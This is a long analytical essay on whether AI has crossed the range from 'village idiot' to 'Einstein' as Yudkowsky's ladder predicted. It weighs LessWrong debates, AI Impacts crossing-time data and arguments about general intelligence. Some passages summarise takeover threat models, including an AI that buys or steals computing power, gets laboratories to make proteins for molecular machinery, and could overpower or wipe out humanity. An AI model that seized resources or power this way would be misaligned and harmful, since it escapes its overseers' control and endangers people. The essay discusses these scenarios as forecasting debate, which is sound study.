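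Bostrom and Yudkowsky also explained why generality matters for safety. A toaster is designed for bread, and cloth put in it may catch fire. A general AI has to be safe in thousands of situations that neither its designers nor its users foresaw. Humans can deal with situations their ancestors never faced, such as the vacuum on the Moon. Bostrom and Yudkowsky were describing a mind that can work out the consequences of its actions in circumstances nobody prepared it for. A program with ten thousand separately trained skills would be far broader than Deep Blue but might still lack this ability.

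Other researchers had defined intelligence in much the same way. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky reviewed 71 definitions collected by the AI researcher Shane Legg. He dismissed the 18 from dictionaries and the 35 from psychologists as "black boxes containing human parts", because they define intelligence in terms of abilities that themselves need explaining. He found the 18 from AI researchers more useful. Among them, Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil defines it as the ability to make the best use of limited resources, including time, to achieve goals. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) reported Legg and Hutter's finding that definitions across the cognitive sciences converge on theirs.

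### Human level and the power to improve AI

Bostrom defined "human level" more precisely than Yudkowsky did. In the fourth chapter of *Superintelligence*, a takeoff begins when a machine reaches the "human baseline", the general intellectual ability of a representative adult with access to the information and tools available in a developed country. He fixed the baseline at roughly its 2014 level so that it wouldn't rise if people became more capable. He set a second mark well above it, at the combined intellectual ability of all humanity.

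The human baseline is a representative adult, who is more capable than the village idiot on the lowest human rung but far less capable than Einstein. Most adults have never done original research, so a machine could reach the baseline without being able to do any. Bostrom allowed the adult to use modern tools, so it would be odd to deny the machine a search engine or a calculator.

Crossover, the point at which the system supplies most of the effort that improves it, may come much later. If a company has 1,000 researchers working on an AI, and the AI contributes as much as one more researcher would, it supplies about 0.1% of the effort. Crossover comes only when it does more than the 1,000 people combined. A machine at the human baseline might contribute nothing, because a representative adult can't do AI research. But once a machine could do the work of one good researcher, its owners might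 quickly run thousands of copies. Yudkowsky and colleagues mentioned this possibility in 2010, when they suggested that there might be a glut of hardware by the time the software was ready.

They wrote in their paper that the first AI with "humanlike AI research abilities" might reach superintelligence faster than researchers and policymakers could develop safety measures. I. J. Good's intelligence explosion begins with a more capable machine, one already past Einstein. He called it an ultraintelligent machine and defined it as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever.

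Yudkowsky (2013) gave the longest account of this in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He identified the key issue as "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much extra thinking power an AI, or the people and AIs working on it, can gain by using thinking power to build better minds. If returns grow only as the logarithm of effort, improvement stalls. With natural logarithms, 1,000 units of work yield about 6.91 units of improvement, and repeating the process with 1,006.91 units yields about 6.915, barely more than the first round. If returns are high, each round makes a larger one possible, and an AI that can rewrite its own software or buy more hardware might improve very quickly.

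He described what the world would look like in each case. With poor returns, engineers could build millions of AIs as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, and life would still go on mostly as before for centuries because the easy discoveries were gone. With moderate returns, which he associated with Hanson, AIs of human ability would gradually speed up economic growth until the world economy doubled every one to twelve months. With high returns, there would be an explosion. An AI at the top of the human range could exist in all three cases, so reaching Einstein's level would not by itself guarantee an explosion.

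In the same paper he wrote that he had invented "efficient cross-domain optimization" for other purposes and that it might not suit this question, because the size of the target a mind hits doesn't correspond closely to anything in the historical record. He suggested thinking of intelligence as the "smartish stuff" that comes out of brains and lets people play chess, price bonds, invent guns and work out gravity by watching lights in the sky. He argued that a definition is part of one's theory, and that early scientists who wanted to know why fire is hot could begin by pointing at burning sticks. This makes it hard for critics or defenders to win the argument by quoting the 2008 formula.

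His idea of self-improvement was just as loose, and included anything that increased the problem-solving ability available to the system. An AI might rewrite its own code, write a successor or an entirely new AI, build a better chip factory, or earn money to buy time on more servers. A population of AIs could also do these things.

### What an AI must do to count

The defenders' strongest support is the demand for generality. In 2006, 2008 and 2011, Yudkowsky described human intelligence as an ability to deal with problems that evolution never prepared people for, and Bostrom co-wrote the 2011 chapter. Defenders are therefore applying the original standard when they say that a large stock of trained skills doesn't meet it. A case that AI has reached the lowest human rung should include evidence that it can learn an unfamiliar kind of task about as well as a slow-witted adult would.

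None of these authors made original research a condition of reaching the lowest human rung, and they could hardly have done so, since the village idiot does no research. Yudkowsky and colleagues required research ability for a rapid rise to superintelligence, and Good required a superhuman designer of machines. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* lists several things that Deep Blue can't do, from checkers, the easiest, to scientific discovery, the hardest. Showing that today's AI can't do original research would count against any claim that AI has passed Einstein, but the critics already deny that it has. To defend the ladder, a defender has to show that AI lacks something the village idiot has.

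Yudkowsky mostly implies that the capability includes acting without human help. His phrase "steering the future" suggests a system that acts, and readers in 2008 saw a difficulty with this. One asked whether Deep Blue would stop being intelligent if it had no human to move its pieces. The same reader imagined a machine that learns what its user wants and recommends a nearly ideal course of action, which seemed intelligent even though it steers nothing. Someone replied that without any way to act, Deep Blue would be impossible to tell from an inert metal box. Under *Optimization*, another reader said he could build some sort of motor vehicle with a workshop, the internet and a junkyard, but only a litter on a desert island. Yudkowsky answered that this was why he spoke of optimization processes rather than optimizers, since building a nuclear power plant takes an economy and a history of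 science.

So he did not require anyone, human or machine, to work alone. Bostrom's crossover is the closest any of these texts comes to an explicit condition, and it requires the system to do most of the work of improving itself, while people can do the rest. Yudkowsky's 2013 explosion scenario does have an AI acting by itself, but that AI is already well into its explosion. It buys or steals computing power and emails DNA sequences to laboratories, which send back proteins that it uses to build molecular machinery. The lowest human rung implies less independence, roughly that of a dull adult who can do a simple job without someone directing every step.

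The critics' best evidence comes from the 2006 chapter. Just before the chapter's arrow shoots past Einstein, AIs can neither speak fluently nor write scientific papers. A village idiot can speak fluently, but writing a good scientific paper takes someone near the top of the human range. Yudkowsky's story leaves no room for years in which a machine can speak fluently but can't write scientific papers.

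A defender can reply that Yudkowsky was explaining why people call machines dumb, not defining a threshold. In 2006 every fluent speaker had a human brain, so fluency was a reliable sign of general ability, though it may be less reliable in a machine that learned to talk by predicting text. This reply is reasonable and fits the emphasis on generality in his other writings. But fluency was his own example, so critics who start counting from the first fluent models are using a sign he gave them.

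## The case that the prediction failed

In September 2025 a user of X (formerly Twitter) wrote that the biggest lesson of the past few years was that the chart with a tiny gap between village idiot and Einstein was "completely wrong". Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance, "at least partially out of youthful idealism", but wrote that one of the few times his peers had made a clear bet against him was on this subject, and that he had won. He added that the stretch in question was less than 7% of AI's 75-year journey, and that arguably AI had reached the village idiot only with GPT-4o or o1, which OpenAI released in 2024.

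A commenter on LessWrong brought up a bet about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who had long argued that takeoff would be gradual. Two AI systems won gold in 2025, and the commenter judged that Yudkowsky had won the bet. But after rereading part of a long debate between the two men, the commenter thought Christiano came out slightly ahead, because he had predicted more investment and revenue before general AI and a smoother rise in coding ability. The bet is some evidence that Yudkowsky was the better judge of how fast AI would improve at competition mathematics. It is weak evidence about how wide the range of human intelligence is, because a school contest is very different from what Einstein did.

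Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research and once worked at Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, responded to the exchange on LessWrong. He called the ladder the most obvious example of Yudkowsky and his colleagues being badly wrong about how AI would go. He said that, as far as he knew, they had completely failed to address this in public, even though it had become more and more obvious over eight years. He wanted Yudkowsky to explain why he had got it wrong and whether the mistake changed his views on the rest of the problem.

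Scholl objected that the essay was about how large differences in intelligence could be in principle, and asked what evidence from the last eight years bore on that. Shlegeris immediately conceded that he had been sloppy. He said he had taken Yudkowsky to be admitting a mistake about how long, how hard or how expensive it would be to get from one level to the next. He also wondered whether Yudkowsky had misread himself in the same way.

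Yudkowsky then said that Shlegeris had understood him correctly and had nothing to take back. He said the mistake was about how long it would take to get from "apparently a village idiot" to "apparently Einstein", and that he hadn't thought either of them was talking about the vastness of the space above.

Yudkowsky, who drew the ladder, says that he believed the time claim and set the time too short. Scholl is still right that the 2008 essay contains no timetable, but defenders can no longer say that critics invented the forecast. The concession doesn't extend to the design-distance claim or the headroom claim, and the word "apparently" limits it to how the systems look from outside. Another participant immediately asked why anyone should put current programs at the village idiot's level, which is the first step in the not-reached defence.

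Scholl also remembered the old takeoff debates as mostly about AI far more advanced than anything that exists. Christiano had expected AI that could make the economy grow by 50% a year to arrive some years before AI that could make it grow by 100%. Neither has arrived, so by that standard takeoff hasn't begun and nobody has seen how fast it goes. This is a good reason not to treat the ladder's failure as proof that a later explosion will be slow. But it doesn't defend the time claim, which is about the human range itself.

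### What the forecasters expected

Several people in the thread thought a few years was close enough to what Yudkowsky had predicted. Shlegeris, replying from memory, said that when he worked at MIRI he had understood Yudkowsky to be making a much stronger claim, that within days, weeks or months AI would go from almost totally incapable of intellectual work to able to overpower humanity. He thought many other predictions from the same circle made sense only if Yudkowsky meant the stronger claim, and he wished everyone, himself included, had been clearer at the time.

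This is one man's recollection, but it agrees with what people wrote. In the 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky had spoken of weeks or hours. Alexander once described a "hard takeoff" in which a toy AI is as smart as a cow on 1 January and by 1 February has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, and started to build a ring around the sun. A cow is well below the village idiot, so that AI would pass through the whole human range in less than a month.

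Shlegeris's version also gives critics their best argument, because it doesn't mention the village idiot. People can dispute whether GPT-4 was smarter than the dullest adult, but it is much harder to argue that GPT-4 was almost totally incapable of intellectual work, or that it could overpower humanity. AI has been somewhere between these two conditions for years, and the forecast did not allow for such a long intermediate period. The not-reached defence doesn't help, since calling the intermediate systems "not yet general" admits that the period exists.

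Yudkowsky had said something close to this in a 2023 interview, two years before the exchange with Shlegeris and soon after OpenAI released GPT-4. He said the model was already hanging around "in a weird, near-human space" for longer than he had been picturing. He blamed a predictable bias, saying he had found it easier to imagine the end, when AI would have all its capabilities, than the middle, when it would have some and lack others. He also said that in 2012 he would not have named large language models as the way forward. Shlegeris's charge that Yudkowsky had never faced the problem in public is therefore too harsh, although in 2023 Yudkowsky described a failure of imagination and only in 2025 said that the distance was larger than he had thought.

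Yudkowsky wasn't alone in this. One LessWrong contributor recalled that before GPT, every machine was either dramatically better or dramatically worse than a person at a given task. A calculator multiplies billions of times faster than anyone but can't write poetry. If someone had described a plan to build GPT, the contributor would have expected it to fail completely or, less probably, to be superintelligent. The contributor had not considered that it might more or less work but be a bit lame.

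### Counting the years

Yudkowsky's 7% of 75 years is five and a quarter years. Counting back from September 2025, that reaches the middle of 2020, about when OpenAI introduced GPT-3. But his other remark puts the village idiot at GPT-4o or o1, which came out only 12 to 16 months before he wrote, or under 2% of the 75 years. The percentage depends heavily on which model one counts as the village idiot, so the table below covers four. It runs to December 2026, when AI will be about 76 years old by his count.

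| Model taken as the lowest human rung | Introduced | Months to December 2026 | Years | Share of AI's history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 79 | 6.6 | 8.7% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 45 | 3.8 | 4.9% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 31 | 2.6 | 3.4% |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 27 | 2.3 | 3.0% |
| *The arrow in Yudkowsky's 2006 chapter* | | 1 | 0.08 | 0.1% |

These crossing times are minimums, and still growing, if AI has not passed Einstein by then, but they are maximums if Noah Smith is right that machines smarter than people are already here. Even if he is right, the crossing could not have taken only a month, because an AI that reached the village idiot's level with o1-preview would have had to pass Einstein in October 2024.

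Yudkowsky said in 2006 that he didn't expect exactly a month, so an overrun of 27 or 79 times is measured against an illustration. A fairer test, which someone proposed on LessWrong soon after GPT-4 appeared, uses the ladder's own proportions. If GPT-2, from February 2019, was roughly as clever as a chimpanzee, and GPT-4 was somewhat above the village idiot, then AI took 49 months over the step that the ladder draws as long. If the step from village idiot to Einstein is a twentieth of that size and progress is steady, it should take about two and a half months. The person who proposed the test allowed more time, reading the ladder as predicting an Einstein-level AI within a year or so, and thought this really unlikely.

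By December 2026, 45 months will have passed since GPT-4, nearly as long as AI took to go from chimpanzee to village idiot. If progress is steady, the distance from village idiot to Einstein is at least nine-tenths of the distance from chimpanzee to village idiot. If a defender counts o1-preview as the village idiot instead, the first step took 67 months and the second will have taken at least 27, so the ratio is still at least two-fifths. Yudkowsky's drawing shows the village idiot and Einstein almost touching. This comparison supports the critics better than measuring the time as a share of AI's history, because it doesn't require deciding what counts as a short time.

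The argument's obvious weakness is its comparison of GPT-2 to a chimpanzee. Nobody has shown that the two were alike, and a reader who answered the question pointed to an argument that GPT-4 was at about the level of a raven. The steady pace of progress is also an assumption, though it may be a reasonable one. Ryan Greenblatt, a colleague of Shlegeris at Redwood, said in the 2025 thread that measures such as the time horizon (the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate) had kept advancing smoothly after GPT-4, if anything somewhat faster. If he is right, AI has spent years in the human range without progress stalling, and it still hasn't passed the top of that range.

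Ruthenis, who attributes the slow crossing to the difficulty of collecting text by brilliant people, answered that this was the wrong measure. Ruthenis argued that a single training run takes a model from nothing to something humanlike and every later advance needs new research by people, whereas the old forecast was about one continuous process that would take a system from nothing to superintelligence. That may well be what Yudkowsky had in mind, but it also means that AI's development has so far differed from the forecast in the respect that made the forecast frightening.

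### Is a few years still nearly vertical?

Some readers of the thread accepted the dates but denied that they counted against the ladder. One wrote that the best available model barely reasoned until December 2024, and that eight months later two systems had won gold at the Olympiad. This reader suggested that the drawing would have aged very well if something at Einstein's level or beyond came within another couple of years. Another reader would still call the result "damn close to a vertical curve" even if getting past Einstein took another AI winter (a period when funding and interest dry up), two theoretical breakthroughs and ten more years.

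How steep a line looks depends on how much time the graph covers. On a graph of AI's 75 years drawn 15 centimetres wide, the time from GPT-4 to December 2026 takes up seven and a half millimetres, so the rise does look steep. A month takes up a sixth of a millimetre, less than the thickness of a pencil line. But on a graph of human evolution, the whole history of computing looks vertical. Shlegeris conceded the same point when he said that ten years is short on a cosmic scale. The curve's appearance can't settle anything until somebody explains why the slope mattered.

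The speed of the crossing mattered because a quick one would leave people no time to correct mistakes. In the passage with the cow, Alexander wrote that if there is no hard takeoff and AI "saunters lazily" from below human to human to superhuman, there will probably be many AIs of about equal ability, which people can adjust until they cooperate well. Something like the first half of this has happened. Since GPT-4, several companies have built models of broadly similar ability, and researchers have had years to find the models' faults and train better ones. In a month they could have done almost none of this. But years may not be enough, and someone who thinks the faults will take decades to fix can be just as worried as before.

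The ten-year version of the reply has a worse problem. The ladder was supposed to correct Alexander's imaginary forecaster, who also put ten years between the average person's level and Einstein's. A defender who counts ten years or more as a success for the ladder makes its prediction agree with the forecaster's. The version with a couple of years avoids this problem and could still turn out to be right. If it does, it would show that the human range is narrower than most people believed but much wider than Yudkowsky believed.

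### How long machines took over single skills

Before anyone had built a large language model, critics already had evidence that AI could be slow to cross the range of human ability. Most of it came from AI Impacts, which compared the dullest humans to rocket cars with broken fuel tanks. Such a car needs an afternoon of tinkering to go fast, whereas a home-made car that has just reached two miles an hour needs about two centuries of engineering.

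The human range also looks wide when measured by what people do. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* cites a 1957 study which found that the most productive researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least. In one year's Putnam competition, a hard mathematics contest for American and Canadian students, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. Both groups consist of people already good enough to be in the field. AI Impacts adds that practice, or skills that have little to do with general ability, might account for some of the difference.

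Chess has the best records. On the Elo rating scale, a beginner is at about 800, and a lead of 400 points makes the stronger player roughly a ten-to-one favourite. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts the crossing at 49 years, from 1957, when a program was rated about 800, to 2006, when a program called Rybka was rated 2902 and the best human rating up to then was Kasparov's 2851. Ending the period at Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov in 1997 would make it 40 years, but winning one match doesn't show that the machine was the stronger player overall. The starting point is less certain, since it comes from a graph in a book that gives no source.

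*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) estimates that AI took more than 30 years to cross the human range in Go, from some time before 1987 to 2017, when the program AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* estimates about 38 years for that game. In the computer game StarCraft, AI took about 21 years to reach the level of strong professionals, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020).

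One case, image classification, supports the prediction. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled pictures, and a program gets five guesses at what each one shows. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image classification* (2020) reports that programs took more than 14 years to match an untrained person and then only three to match a trained one.

| Skill | First attempt to beginner | Beginner to the best humans |
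|---|---|---|
| Chess | about 0 years | about 49 years |
| Go | under 19 years | over 30 years |
| English draughts | about 4 years | about 38 years |
| StarCraft | about 0 years | about 21 years |
| ImageNet pictures | over 14 years | 3 years (untrained to trained person) |

In all the games, AI took longer to cross the human range than to reach it, which is the opposite of what the ladder implies. The image results fit the ladder fairly well. The top four rows don't show, however, that a general AI will need decades.

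One problem with counting years is that the count depends on how fast the inputs grew. A LessWrong contributor observed that computer hardware improved between a hundredfold and a thousandfold every decade while chess programs gained a steady 400 or so Elo points per decade. The human range, from 800 to the record of 2882, is a little over 2,000 points, so crossing it at that rate takes about 52 years, close to the 49 that AI Impacts found. Those 49 years therefore largely reflect how chess strength responds to growth in computing power. The contributor thought that hardware, software and spending were now pushing AI forward faster than that.

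Progress is sometimes slow because the field lacks the right method. Go programs hardly improved from the early 1990s to the early 2010s. Then a new way of searching through possible moves brought them to a respectable level, and AlphaGo added reinforcement learning and beat the best players within a few years. A successor taught itself chess and Go from nothing and surpassed every human after some hours of playing against itself. Critics don't count those hours because the first programs to play like a dull human were decades older, and they are right if the question is about the history of a whole field. But Yudkowsky was mostly imagining one system that improves itself, and something like what he pictured has happened for one system in one game.

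These programs also could not speed up their own development. A stronger chess program, for example, is no better at designing chess programs. AI Impacts conceded that its crossing times are weaker evidence about a future in which AI improves itself, but thought the width of the human range relative to the range of ability below it should still be informative.

Matthew Barnett, who had written on LessWrong about Grace's figures, thought the figures conflated how well people do a task with how well they learn one. Magnus Carlsen could beat him at chess blindfolded, but Carlsen has practised for hours a day since he was five. Barnett guessed that people differ much less in how fast they learn than in how well they perform. By that measure, machines looked much weaker than their victories suggested, since AlphaGo needed about a hundred million games to reach the standard that Lee Sedol reached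 in about 50,000. If the ladder ranks the ability to learn, the years a program takes to go from poor to excellent chess don't measure a step on it.

One of Barnett's readers objected that bright plumbers differ from dull ones precisely in how quickly they become experts. Another wrote that anyone who has taught people who struggle to read will not believe that everyone learns at similar speeds. Barnett later made the more modest claim that learning rates are highly unequal, but less so than the skill people end up with.

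The data on when programs passed each human level are often poor. *The range of human intelligence* warns that most of its examples are board games. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, a later project that set out to time more skills, largely gave up on the original question for practical reasons. One was that programmers had tested their machines on some tasks only against experts, so there was no record of when those programs passed a beginner.

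The history of game-playing programs does suggest a reason to expect slow progress through the human range. Chess programs could spot short tactical tricks better than any human long before they could beat the best players, because they were weak at long-term planning and good opponents exploited that. A machine's results depend mostly on its strengths while it is far below human level, but on its weaknesses once it gets close. Those weaknesses may improve slowly even as its strengths become extreme. A LessWrong contributor who knew this history expected the same of language models. The contributor's reasoning, which conflicts with one of Yudkowsky's arguments from 2006, was that chimpanzees and humans probably have much the same gaps in their thinking, so the speed of evolution from one to the other is a poor guide to the progress of a machine with different gaps. An AI built much like a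 brain might cross the human range quickly, but a very alien one would be more likely to get stuck on things that people find easy.

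## The case that AI has not reached the lowest human rung

Counting the years since GPT-4 or o1 makes sense only if one of those models had reached the village idiot's level in the capability that the ladder ranks. Defenders who deny this can put their argument as three premises:

1. The ladder ranks general capability.
2. Skills that a system learned from human text, however many, do not show that it has this capability.
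3. Current models have the skills but lack the capability.

So AI has not reached the lowest human rung, and nobody has yet had a chance to test the time claim.

Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's early writings support premise 1 well. Premise 2 only discredits one kind of evidence. Someone who accepts premise 2 but doubts premise 3 should say that nobody knows whether AI has reached the lowest rung, so the critics' case would be unproven but not refuted. The defence therefore depends on premise 3, and defenders have given quite different reasons for believing it.

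### Less general than a child

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argued that superhuman AI would probably wipe out humanity. In *Isn’t ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), part of the book's online supplement, they guessed that OpenAI's GPT-5 was "still less general at reasoning than a human child". GPT-5 can recite from more textbooks than any child, but they suspected that it had memorised an enormous number of shallow patterns where a child uses deeper ones, with results that are sometimes better and sometimes worse. ChatGPT felt dumber to them than a person in some deep sense, and not only because chatbots remember past events poorly.

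They did not claim to know what was missing. A little more scale might be enough, as it may have been to produce the difference between chimpanzees and people. Or the design behind ChatGPT might be too shallow, and the models might be making up for it with huge amounts of practice. Engineers might then need one clever invention or four.

This is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's post on X that September, which said AI had arguably reached the village idiot with GPT-4o or o1. Both models predate GPT-5, and if GPT-5 reasons less generally than a child, they can hardly have matched even a dull adult. His word "apparently" removes the contradiction, since a model may look like a village idiot from outside and still lack whatever makes a village idiot's intelligence general. But the forecast he withdrew was also about appearances, from "apparently a village idiot" to "apparently Einstein", and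 he did not defend it by arguing that AI had yet to reach the village idiot.

He and Soares wrote that the answer to the question in their title could be yes or no, depending on what someone means by "generally intelligent". The phrase might mean that AI has whatever combination of abilities produced human civilisation, or only that people now seriously argue about whether humans or AIs are smarter. They wrote that their case for alarm does not depend on the answer.

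### A difference in kind

In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (2023), Ruthenis argued that general intelligence, which he thinks the models lack, is all or nothing. He compared it to Turing-completeness, the property that lets a system compute anything that any computer can, given enough time and memory. Turing-completeness takes little to achieve, but a system that just misses it is far weaker than one that just meets it. He thinks people have a similar property that lets them model any mathematical object, using pen and paper when it won't fit in their heads. They can also treat a mass of traders as a market or a series of chess moves as a strategy, and work out new methods for unfamiliar problems without much trial and error.

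To show how a model might do without this, Ruthenis imagined giving one a nonsense word, telling it that the word equals −1, and asking for three plus the word. The model answers 2, although the word has almost certainly never been used as a variable in its training text. He argues that training has left the model with something like a blank form, with one space for a variable's name and another for its value, which the model fills in. Above that form are more general ones, first for arithmetic equations, then for equations in general, and near the top for mathematical reasoning. Other stacks of forms cover philosophy, physics and literary analysis. A request to ponder the meaning of life in the manner of Genghis Khan draws on several stacks. There are so many possible combinations that one will fit almost any prompt.

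On this theory, only training can create a new form, so the model can't make one itself. Psychologists distinguish crystallized intelligence, which is accumulated knowledge and skill, from fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about something new. Ruthenis argues that language models have a great deal of crystallized intelligence but no fluid intelligence. If so, a village idiot who knows almost nothing would be general in a way that GPT-4 was not.

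The theory also explains why Ruthenis still expects the prediction to come true. He thinks all minds with the general-intelligence property are equally general, but differ in how much processing power they give it and in how often and how skilfully they use it. That makes Einstein and the village idiot variations on one design, as Yudkowsky said. Companies already train models on a vast scale, so if somebody finds out how to instil the missing property, the first AI to have it will get far more computing power than it needs. Ruthenis thinks that AI might go from the first trace of general intelligence to superintelligence within a few steps of a single training run.

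Ruthenis allowed for a more gradual path, since people had modern brains for thousands of years before they built cities. An AI might begin with a weak version of the property while its old heuristics still made most of its decisions. He admitted that nobody could tell such an AI from one without the property by watching what it does. An AI without the property might play a new board game well because the game resembles others it has seen. His conclusive test was to invent a new field of science on the spot, which he thought only a strongly superintelligent system could do. This weakens premise 3, because by his account a language model could already be a village idiot without anyone knowing.

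The remaining evidence was an impression that the models' ideas were stale and less creative than an average person's, and the fact that they had made no scientific breakthroughs. This was fair evidence in 2023, but it is weaker now that AI has solved open problems in mathematics.

A reader of the 2023 post doubted that any such property was left to find. Over the decades people have said that logic, planning, strategy games, language and art each required some core of generality, and each time engineers managed the task by breaking it into parts. The reader added that Turing-completeness is a strange comparison for Ruthenis to make, because even a computer with a single instruction can have it. If thinking is as easy to achieve, the neural networks of 1995 may already have crossed the threshold.

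Ruthenis replied that without true generality, people would find the world more baffling. They would watch octopuses carry out sequences of actions that plainly benefited the octopuses and have no idea why the actions worked, whereas people can always figure out what an animal is doing. This is some evidence that humans can understand a great deal, but it doesn't show that a sharp line separates them from everything less able, or which side of such a line a language model is on.

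### Smooth progress and hidden thresholds

Greenblatt objected to the idea that the models have stalled, saying that measured progress has continued steadily since GPT-4. He also said that performance rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of computing power. If ten times the computing power adds ten points to a test score, a hundred times adds twenty, and nothing unusual happens as the score passes a human's. Ruthenis had thought that a model's learning curve flattened during training in a way that supported him, but he withdrew the remark after looking it up.

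He gave a better answer in *A Bear Case*, a 2025 post, where he expected the models to keep improving, but in ways that have less and less to do with "getting generally smarter". He did not think any known method would be enough for general AI. This view is consistent with all of Greenblatt's curves, which is also its weakness, because a defender who discounts every rising measure needs to name one that would count. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who also writes on the Alignment Forum, has met the opposite attitude in some of the people he argues with. They dismiss talk of whether an AI has concepts and consider rising benchmarks sufficient for forecasting, which at least gives them something to measure.

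Yudkowsky and Soares take a more careful position in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, another part of the supplement. They accept that AI's time horizon, as measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, has grown roughly exponentially. But they point out that a smooth curve can still have a threshold on it. Their example is the nuclear chain reaction, which Yudkowsky also used in 2006. So Greenblatt's curves can't rule out a threshold ahead, but they aren't evidence for one either. Fermi's team knew from theory where the critical point was, and nobody has a comparable theory for AI.

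### Knowledge in place of intelligence

A LessWrong contributor, who said they were not confident in the idea, suggested that mental performance depends on at least two things, intelligence and knowledge, and that a lot of one can make up for a shortage of the other. On this view, language models know vastly more than any person, including many methods for solving problems, and this hides the ways they are not very smart.

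A toy formula with made-up numbers shows how this could produce a slow crossing:

performance = intelligence × log₁₀ (things known)

Suppose a score equals intelligence multiplied by the base-10 logarithm of the number of things known. A person with an intelligence of 10 who knows 10,000 things scores 40. A model with an intelligence of 4 must know 10 billion things to match that score. It could reach 44 by becoming a tenth more intelligent, but if its makers only know how to add knowledge, it must know 100 billion things. Each further 4 points takes another tenfold increase in knowledge, so the model moves slowly through the human range of performance while its intelligence stays at 4. Someone watching the scores would conclude that the range from dull to brilliant is wide, even though small changes in a brain might make the difference between the village idiot and Einstein.

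Unlike Ruthenis's version, this one is compatible with models having some general intelligence and with AI having spent years near human level, and it explains why that happened.

François Chollet, who created a set of visual puzzles called ARC to test whether AI can solve unfamiliar problems, made an early version of this argument. According to *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a 2024 LessWrong post, he held that models only seem to reason because they have seen so many problems. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the puzzles, has since verified an AI score of 98% on the original set. Anyone defending this argument now has to say that training prepared the models for those puzzles too, which critics call moving the goalposts.

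The proposal is easier to test if intelligence means learning from little data. The LessWrong contributor suggested counting the examples a system needs to grasp a concept or reach a given level at a task. Barnett's comparison of Lee Sedol with AlphaGo suggests that people need far fewer examples than AI systems do.

One reply is that a person starts with a large advantage from evolution. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* contrasts a child's tiny supply of data with a genome of a few billion bits, and guesses that hundreds of millions of decisions tested by evolution went into the brain's design. The gap narrows if those decisions count as part of the child's learning. But the ladder ranks brains as evolution left them, so a village idiot who learns a new chore quickly because of what his ancestors went through still counts as a quick learner.

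The other reply is that engineers never tried to make game-playing programs learn from little data, because the programs can very easily generate their own practice games. The programs are also small. By one very rough estimate, their networks are about a hundredth the size of a language model's and a thousandth to a ten-thousandth the size of a human brain. Larger networks learn more from each example, so a small program would need more examples than a brain even if its learning method were as good. This is a good reason to think the shortfall may be easy to fix, but it is no reason to think anyone has fixed it, and premise 3 is about what current models can do.

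Several contributors have since described the same gap as one between crystallized and fluid intelligence, and one of them thinks pretraining gives a model only weak fluid intelligence. Reinforcement learning then makes the model genuinely strong on the topics it has practised, but it fails on material too far from them. People, by contrast, can often reason well about subjects they hardly know.

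Writers define these terms differently, however. *Knowledge, Reasoning, and Superintelligence* defines crystallized intelligence as how well a system does with very little thinking, such as a single pass through its network, and fluid intelligence as how much better it does when it uses all the thinking it has available. By that definition, any model that solves more problems after reasoning at length has fluid intelligence, and o1 had plenty, though it had none by Ruthenis's definition. Using the distinction to place AI on the ladder requires choosing between these definitions, and Yudkowsky's emphasis on problems that nobody prepared for favours Ruthenis's.

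The contributor who proposed the exchange between knowledge and intelligence also wondered whether the two can be separated, since intelligence may simply be knowing how to solve problems.

### The sources of human power

Another participant in the 2025 thread challenged Yudkowsky to say what made "apparently a village idiot" a sensible description of AI models. The participant granted that AI is certainly gaining intelligence if the word only means scores on tests that people like, but called that "a dumb way to use that word". The important question, in the participant's view, was whether the models' abilities come from "generators" (underlying sources) similar enough to those behind humanity's effect on the world that one could expect the models to be dangerous soon.

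On this view, the village idiot has his place on the ladder because he shares the sources of ability that let humans build cities and rockets. Passing an exam he would fail does not show that a machine shares them too.

Nobody knows what those sources are, though, and one serious candidate suits language models rather well. A critic in the same thread cited experiments comparing human infants with chimpanzees. The infants stand out less for solving problems than for understanding what other people intend and for copying, even copying steps that serve no purpose. Human power may come largely from copying what earlier people worked out and adding a little to it. The Moon landings, for example, depended on knowledge that people did not have on the savannah. If this is right, a system trained to imitate human writing has one of the main sources, and it copies far more than any infant could.

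The same critic doubted that people have a general problem-solving core separate from their specific knowledge. Training in one field rarely improves performance in a distant one. Nobel laureates sometimes go on to hold silly opinions outside their subject, which is odd if a general ability made them brilliant within it.

A third participant answered that infants don't merely copy actions but play them through in their own minds and keep extracting ideas from them. That may be true, but the argument also requires evidence that the models do nothing similar. The evidence in the thread neither establishes nor refutes the core claim. The laureates are a weak argument against it, because laureates and village idiots both have the general intelligence that the ladder refers to, and failing to transfer expertise is different from failing to learn a new chore.

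### Worse than the worst professional

In the plainest version of this case, a commenter in the 2025 thread asked whether AI working by itself was yet as good as the worst members of a profession. The commenter's instinct was that for many professions it was not, even though AI might be better at most of the separate tasks and very helpful to the people doing the job. Therapy and tutoring seemed to be exceptions. If AI can't replace even weak professionals, the "village idiot to Einstein" prediction "might technically not be falsified", although the commenter thought the spirit of it might be.

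Even a bad lawyer is far above the lowest human rung, so an AI that can't do a lawyer's job may still equal the village idiot, who couldn't do it either. A fairer test would be a simple desk job that a dull adult could learn and then do without someone checking every step. Physical work should not count, because Yudkowsky was ranking intelligence.

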